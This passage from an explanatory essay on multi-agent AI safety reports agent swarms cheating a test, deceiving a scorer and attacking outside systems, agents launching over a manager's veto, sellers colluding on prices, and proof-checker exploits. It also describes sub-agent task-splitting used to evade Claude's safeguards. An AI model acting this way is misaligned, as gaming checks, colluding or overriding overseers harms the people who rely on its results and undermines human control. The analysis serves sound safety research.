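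Some agents went further and ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. Let *c* be the chance of passing that an agent gives up, *b* the benefit to the others and *w* the weight it gives to their success. The agent should volunteer if *wb* is greater than *c*. Many volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, because their transcripts showed that they had already seen the flag. For them *c* was close to zero, so even a very small *w* was enough. One reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", so sacrifice was rational. But the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew its own version minutes before submitting its work, because the risk to its task was too high. The sacrifices therefore show that some agents gave weight to their peers' success, though that weight may have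 been small.

Alternatively, the group itself may have had a goal. Its projects outlasted individual agents. When the agent that started the main board ran low on budget, it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task. The newcomer then directed work by hundreds of others. METR believes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone. *When models identify as a swarm* proposes a mechanism in which agents pick up the identity of a "swarm member" from their peers and write messages that pass it on, so the identity spreads faster as more agents adopt it.

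This mechanism could operate without making the swarm an agent, because a thousand individuals could each come to care about the group. The evidence that the swarm was a single agent is weaker. Its members overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and some opposed its methods. Anderson expects swarms to develop more ambitious goals than their members have, partly because agents with ambitious goals need more help and so recruit more. But he acknowledges that this swarm kept to the modest goal of passing a test.

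A third explanation is that the goal came from the situation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. After the incident, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model attacked outside infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and scaffold of its public products.

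*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that OpenAI describes prompting an agent to stay within bounds as reducing misalignment, when it may only suppress the symptoms. Such a prompt could leave the agent's goal of a high score intact, so the misaligned behaviour might return under an untested prompt. The situation can't be the whole explanation for how agents behave either, because every model in Anthropic's experiment faced the same one, yet Sonnet 4.6 mostly fought on while Mythos 5 nearly always made peace.

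A combination of these explanations fits the evidence best. Each agent had a strong tendency to seek a passing score, an impossible task turned that tendency towards cheating, and messages from peers then led some agents to work for the group instead. This is a problem for the canonical view, in which the designer settles an agent's objective in advance. Anderson argues that goals which appear only in certain contexts can still be dangerous, because many instances may meet the same context and change their behaviour together.

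### Whether there was a goal at all

Some critics reject the question. Gardner and Baulin reported the view that language-model software has no goals apart from its prompts. The computer scientist Newport makes a similar argument about this incident in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, where he describes an agent as just a simple program that calls a model in a loop. He says that if the loop runs for thousands of steps without supervision, the system will probably drift away from what its operator wanted. Newport also warns against relying on the reasoning that such models write out. Studies have found that this reasoning can be plausible but unrelated to how the model reached its answer, and a model trained on science fiction may imitate the rebellious machines in those stories.

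The warning about written reasoning is a serious problem for METR's table of motives, which depends on what the agents wrote, but less of a problem for conclusions based on what they did. Agents that already had the correct flag kept working for days on ways to deceive a scorer. That would be strange behavior for agents that were drifting, but it makes sense if they were trying to pass and believed that the scorer would check their methods.

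A reader of Newport's post replied that taking Dennett's intentional stance towards the agents produces a testable prediction: they would not have done much of what they did if they hadn't believed that the scorer would check their methods. This use of "goal" requires only that the behaviour be consistent enough to predict, not that the agents feel or understand anything.

The claim that the goals came only from prompts is also ambiguous. If "prompt" means the operator's instructions, the claim is false here, because those instructions ruled out the methods the agents used. If it means everything in an agent's context, including messages from other agents, the claim is close to saying that the situation explains the agents' behavior, and it has the same trouble accounting for why different models act differently in the same context.

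Liability doesn't depend on whether an agent "really" wanted anything. Newport himself wants strict rules that hold companies responsible for any damage their agents cause, whatever the explanation. A court applying such a rule would need to know what the system did and who ran it. To decide whether the company should have expected the harm, the court would also need to know how consistently the system behaves that way.

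### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could separate the effects of impossible tasks, persuasive peers and weak safeguards by varying each one independently in a sealed copy of the test, with a simulated outside company to attack. Observing another incident would not help much, because the three would probably occur together again.

| Change | If agents pursue their own scores | If agents pursue the group's aims | If the situation produces the goal |
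|---|---|---|---|
| Give agents solvable tasks, and have peers ask for help that would use up their budgets | They finish their own tasks | They help and fail their own tasks | Few help, because they are not stuck |
| Tell agents truthfully that the flag alone is enough | Those that have the flag submit it and stop | They stay to help agents that still lack it | They stop if uncertainty about the scorer was the trigger |
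| Move agents that joined the attack to ordinary work, with their memories intact | They cheat again wherever it raises their scores | They try to contact the group again | They do the work as instructed |

The experimenter could test whether the messages supplied information or social pressure by giving some agents the same technical facts in an ordinary document that doesn't mention other agents. If these agents attacked just as often, the swarm's main contribution was information.

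Testing the role of sub-agent training requires a different comparison, between two versions of one model that differ only in whether they had that training. Both would receive the same requests, some from an orchestrator with the authority to assign work and some from a stranger. A model that had learned to defer to agents in general would obey both senders about equally, while one that had learned its proper role would obey only the orchestrator. The experimenter should score the agents' actions rather than their stated reasons. Each condition would need many runs because agents built on the same model can respond differently to the same situation, as they did in July, when only some of those that read the same board walked away.

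## Does overseeing each agent amount to overseeing the system?

Suppose Ana's firm has fifty employees, and each employee's agent may spend up to $100 without asking. A railway announces that cheap train tickets to a trade fair will go off sale at noon. The firm is sending only four people, but every agent buys a $100 ticket in case its user has to go, so the firm spends $5,000. An auditor who checks the agents one by one finds that every purchase was within the limit.

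The auditor can check that much because the agents fit the canonical view, which gives an overseer a good deal to work with:

| Property of each agent | What it lets an overseer do |
|---|---|
| Identifiable | Register the agent and name a person responsible for it |
| Encapsulated | Set its permissions and log what crosses its boundary |
| Has a design objective | Test it against that objective before anyone relies on it |
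| Autonomous | Stop the behaviour by stopping the agent that controls it |

If one undivided program bought everyone's tickets, the auditor would find it harder to tell which part bought Ben's, or to switch that part off without affecting Ana.

Whether these measures also protect the system depends on whether safety is compositional, meaning that a group has it whenever every member does. Some safety rules compose. If none of the fifty agents ever sends money abroad, the group never does, because every payment comes from one of them. A $100 limit on each agent does not compose, but the firm can calculate the worst case by multiplying the limit by the number of agents, and can have its payment software enforce a shared budget of, say, $1,000. Without a shared budget, the firm can't calculate the worst case once agents can start sub-agents with their own limits, because it doesn't know how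 many agents there will be.

Other harms don't show up in any single action or in any total. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude for espionage. Anderson describes how the group got past the model's safeguards by having Claude split the work into harmless-looking subtasks and give them to Claude sub-agents. Jennings warned in 2000 that people might be unable to predict such emergent behaviour from the individual agents. For a few properties, researchers have since worked out when and why a system can lack a property that each of its agents has.

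### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is corrigible if it lets humans correct it or shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group. It extends a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017.

In the original game, one agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. Acting is worth *u* to both the agent and the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows *u*, but the agent has only a belief about it. If the agent waits, the human approves the action with probability

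e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1),

where β measures how prone the human is to error. When β is close to zero, the human approves good actions and rejects bad ones. When β is very large, the human might as well toss a coin. The agent is corrigible if it expects at least as much from waiting as from either alternative.

By waiting, the agent gains the benefit of the human's knowledge but exposes itself to the human's mistakes. Suppose its belief about *u* is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues prove that it is corrigible exactly when

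|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An uncertain agent therefore defers more readily than a confident one, and any agent defers less to a human it considers unreliable.

In the two-agent version, one human oversees both agents, which choose among the three options at the same time and cannot communicate. The human and both agents receive the same payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it will be, and each knows what the other believes. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other agent is off. The group is corrigible if it is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to wait, meaning that neither would gain by changing only its own choice, and if no equilibrium contains an agent that would do better by not waiting.

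The answer depends on how the values of the two agents' actions combine. If their joint value is the sum *u*₁ + *u*₂, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group, and the proof extends to any number of agents. Whatever the second agent does adds the same expected amount to each of the first agent's options, so the first agent chooses as it would alone. Agrawal and colleagues show that when the values do not add, individually corrigible agents may no longer choose to wait.

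In their example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent, and a marketing manager can veto both. An agent "acts" if it launches its campaign over her veto. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and their joint value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. A single agent's threshold for acting is then 0.5, so either agent would wait if it were alone.

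Now suppose the first agent expects the second to launch. It has to consider how much its own campaign would change the result:

*z* = (0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂) − *u*₂ = 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂.

The mean of *z* is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384. Its variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, which gives a threshold of 0.16. Since the mean is well above the threshold, the first agent launches without waiting. For the second agent, the mean is 0.576 and the threshold is 0.36, so it also launches without waiting. The table gives each agent's expected payoff, with the first agent's listed first. Switching off is never the best choice in these cases.

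| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **First agent waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Both agents expect a higher payoff if both wait than if both launch. But if the second agent waits, the first does slightly better by launching, and the second then does better by launching as well. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. By the same calculation, both agents launching is an equilibrium whenever each expects its own campaign to be worth between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other's to be worth the negative of that amount, so the example doesn't depend on 0.48 being so close to 0.5.

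The result holds only if the human is fallible and the agents can override her. If the manager always picked the best option open to her, waiting for her decision would be at least as good as launching, whatever the other agent did, because she could choose anything the agent could have chosen itself. And if the advertising software refuses every launch she hasn't approved, the agents' preferences no longer matter. The theorem is therefore a warning about agents that defer only by choice, and a reason to put the off-switch in software the agents don't control.

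Joint values that add exactly are also a very special case. If running both campaigns brought an extra 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would compare 0.55 with the threshold of 0.5 and stop waiting. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have fixed beliefs and cannot talk, and that communication or taking turns might improve or worsen the outcome.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each side gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system would wait if the other were off. With both running, both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so a system that expects the other to act will act too. The payoffs are invented, but the reasoning is familiar from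 arms races between humans.

### One agent compared with an organisation

Finding out whether composition fails in ordinary work takes an experiment, because a theorem can show only that it may fail. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents on the same model, so any difference in their results comes from how the work is organised.

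In ten of the twelve tasks, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. One task, in which a regional bank wants higher profits, was based on the lender Countrywide Financial, which had pursued profits through discriminatory loans that led to a $335 million settlement. The team's managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails until one of them wrote the proposal. The single agent was given a list of the same roles and told to imagine their discussion. Another model graded each proposal for business value and, separately, for ethics, using eight criteria adapted from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

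The other two tasks were software projects. One was a news recommender for a site where fake stories attract more views. The second was a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

With the model Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which count as perfectly ethical and were more common among single agents, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. Human raters scored 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. They gave the single agents 0.72 out of 1 and the teams 0.38.

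The transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager divided the work, constraints that it left out of a subtask tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that only had to search the web or forecast revenue did not. Objections also failed to spread between agents. In the consultancy, agents ignored colleagues who raised concerns and then stopped emailing them. In one run of the news project, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

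Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 changed the results considerably. The table shows how far a team's ethics score fell below a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more ethical by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, though differences appeared in some scenarios. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

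These results support the claim that ethical agents do not automatically make an ethical team. They don't show that a team will usually behave worse than its members, and the Opus 4.5 figures suggest that better models can nearly close the gap on some tasks. Anthropic has released several models since, so the current size of the gap is unknown. But a developer could not have predicted from single-agent tests which of the three gaps would remain, so there is good reason to test the team as well.

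### Sellers that agree and groups that miss the answer

Shen and colleagues' agents worked for one client, whereas Anthropic tested agents with competing interests in a pricing game for three to eight sellers. Every seller paid the same wholesale price of 10 and had instructions to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of the game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

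Suppose customers want 90 units and three sellers all charge 15. Each sells 30 units and makes a profit of 150. A seller that cuts its price to 14 sells all 90 and makes 360, but if the others respond until the price reaches 10, nobody makes a profit. The sellers would do best to agree not to cut prices, at the customers' expense.

When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public list of offers.

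The version with a private channel gives clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers that had competed their prices down to cost would also charge the same, and Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost these prices were. In both versions, a test of any one seller would show an agent faithfully pursuing its principal's profit. No agent in this game has the customers as its principal, so none is designed to protect them.

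Unlike the sellers, who shared information too well, some groups share too little. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Xavier and Yasmin. All four know the same three facts in Xavier's favour, and each also knows a different fact in Yasmin's. Each agent's facts favour Xavier three to one, but their combined facts favour Yasmin four to three.

In Anthropic's hidden-information task, agents discuss a choice and then vote. Only groups running Mythos 5 usually chose correctly. Over 400 runs per model, groups running the other models were right at most 36% of the time, much less often than a coin toss. The same models could weigh the facts well alone, so an examiner who tested only individual judgment would have approved every member of the groups that failed.

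Making the agents more trusting wouldn't solve this. In a related test, an agent chose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An agent that gives more weight to a lone dissenter will do better at hiring but worse when the dissenter is the liar. Anthropic points out that courts, reputations and peer review help people decide whom to trust, and that agents have no equivalent yet.

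### Agents that reported other agents

Groups can also notice misconduct that an overseer of individuals would miss. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment from *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which Davide Paglieri and five colleagues published on 3 September 2026. The researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents shared a library of what they had learned. One found a flaw in the simple program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through the library to every unsolved problem.

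Most of the agents obeyed the instruction not to cheat, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Some also audited the fake proofs, warned their peers, refused to continue and filed complaints, although no human had alerted them to the problem. The newsletter Import AI (2026) adds that these agents lacked the tools to counter the cheats.

The average behavior of individual agents would have been a poor guide to the swarm's safety. Although 86% of the agents followed the rules, the other 14% were enough to fill the remaining problems with false results. Testing a single agent also wouldn't reveal the whistleblowing, because that agent would have no others to report.

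The agents that cheated and those that criticised them used the same channels. The Next Web reports the conclusion that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would have removed the audit. Paglieri and colleagues compare the library to the shared pastures and fisheries studied by the economist Elinor Ostrom, whose users need rules, penalties that increase with repeated offences, and a say in setting both. This is only one experiment. Some agents also objected in the intrusion at Hugging Face, but METR found that their objections rarely changed what the others did. Reporting a cheat protects the system only if somebody has the authority and means to respond.

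### Remedies and who can apply them

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts such failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or the people around them. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete or act independently. The paper also lists seven risk factors, including network effects and the emergence of agency in a group. Anderson quotes its warning about "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

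The taxonomy is a diagnostic tool, useful mainly to researchers and regulators, and it matters because different failures can need opposite remedies. A better private channel might have helped the four agents choose Yasmin, but the sellers used a private channel to fix prices. The taxonomy relies on the canonical property of a design objective, because telling miscoordination from conflict requires knowing what the agents are trying to achieve. It is harder to apply to Shen and colleagues' consultancies, where the agents shared a goal and reached it more effectively than one agent did, but lost an ethical constraint in the process.

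Developers can start to prevent failures by limiting each agent. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend building systems from agents whose information, skills, tools and budgets are deliberately limited. For example, no single agent should have access to private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication at once, because a stranger could then use text on a web page to make the agent send out the data.

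This proposal relies on encapsulation, because a limit does little if an agent can get round its own boundary. It also needs narrow connections between agents. Suppose Ana's firm gives one agent access to her diary and lets another read and answer strangers' emails. Neither agent has the full dangerous combination, but the pair does if the email agent can ask the diary agent anything and forward the reply. The firm could prevent this by letting the diary agent answer only with a free time slot. Hyland and colleagues recommend interfaces of this kind, with fixed input and output types and a log that people can read.

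They argue that such a system is easier to check because an inspector can verify each component against a narrow contract. They concede that bounded agents can produce emergent behaviour harder to predict than one model's, and that an orchestrator with access to everything would bring back the original problem. They reply that messages between agents are at least easier to read than the inside of a large network. In Shen and colleagues' transcripts, however, the agents with narrow tasks were the ones that overlooked the ethical problem, and the sub-agents in the GTG-1002 campaign saw only harmless pieces of it. Giving agents narrow tasks limits the damage each can do alone but also makes them less able to recognise damage they do together. At least one component or person therefore has to see the whole task and have the power to stop it.

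Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, put more of the protection around the agents. They work at Google DeepMind and are concerned that artificial general intelligence might first emerge from a network of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent. They propose that agents trade with one another in a controlled market, separated from the open internet and the real financial system by gates that people monitor. Its operator would have several instruments:

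- Charges for costs that agents impose on others. An agent that fills a shared database with text 95% redundant with existing entries would pay a high fee, because it makes searches worse for everybody.
- Circuit breakers, which slow or halt trading when a warning sign appears, such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents.
- Deposits that an agent must make before it accepts a high-stakes task, and loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
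- Unforgeable IDs that link every agent to a legal owner, including agents that other agents create.

A circuit breaker could have stopped the train ticket purchases after the tenth identical order. Fees and deposits work only if agents have goals, because a charge deters only an agent that takes its costs into account. The agents must also be identifiable, since otherwise one that lost its deposit could return under another name.

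Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety. Every connection that makes the market useful to the outside world can also let harm spread beyond it, and a fast system could overwhelm the humans who approve its actions. Price-fixing is a particular problem. The operator could search transactions for suspicious patterns among supposedly independent agents, but Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages. They combine the market with three further layers of protection: safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. The layers protect well only if they mostly fail independently, which is doubtful if the overseers run on the same model as the agents they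 judge.

Both proposals assume that somebody can set the rules. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, ask who that is. They argue that the whole system has to be governed because failures "do not decompose across individual agents". They identify conditions that make a failure more likely, trace how these could lead to a failure and then to harm, and look for points where someone could intervene. They divide deployments into three tiers by who governs the agents.

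Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as Ana's firm does. It can cap total spending and the number of sub-agents, ensure that shutting down an orchestrator also stops everything it started, and give each agent a time limit in case that fails. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules. If the fifty ticket buyers belonged to fifty firms on one booking platform, only the platform's operator could see and limit the total. Open environments have no central authority.

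This approach relies most on organisational relationships, because the available controls depend on who has authority over whom. A firm can easily misjudge its tier. For example, if a customer starts using an agent to deal with a system the firm built for human customers, the system then contains an agent that the firm doesn't govern.

Reid and colleagues also explain why good records may not be enough to assign blame. The records may be incomplete, or too complicated for an investigator to find the decisive step. In some cases, such as the fifty train tickets, there is no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better logs can help with the first two problems but not the third, so Reid and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which roles are accountable for the system. A named person can still fail to oversee it if the agents make more decisions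 than anyone can review. The firm should therefore set a maximum workload for its reviewers and slip known errors into their queue to measure how many they catch.

Few organisations have yet tested such controls under demanding conditions. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, apart from coding tools that start their own sub-agents. The open tier is the least settled. If the fifty buyers meet on the open internet, nobody has authority over the total. Ana's firm can only restrict its own agent's actions there or join others in adopting shared standards, which bind only those who adopt them.
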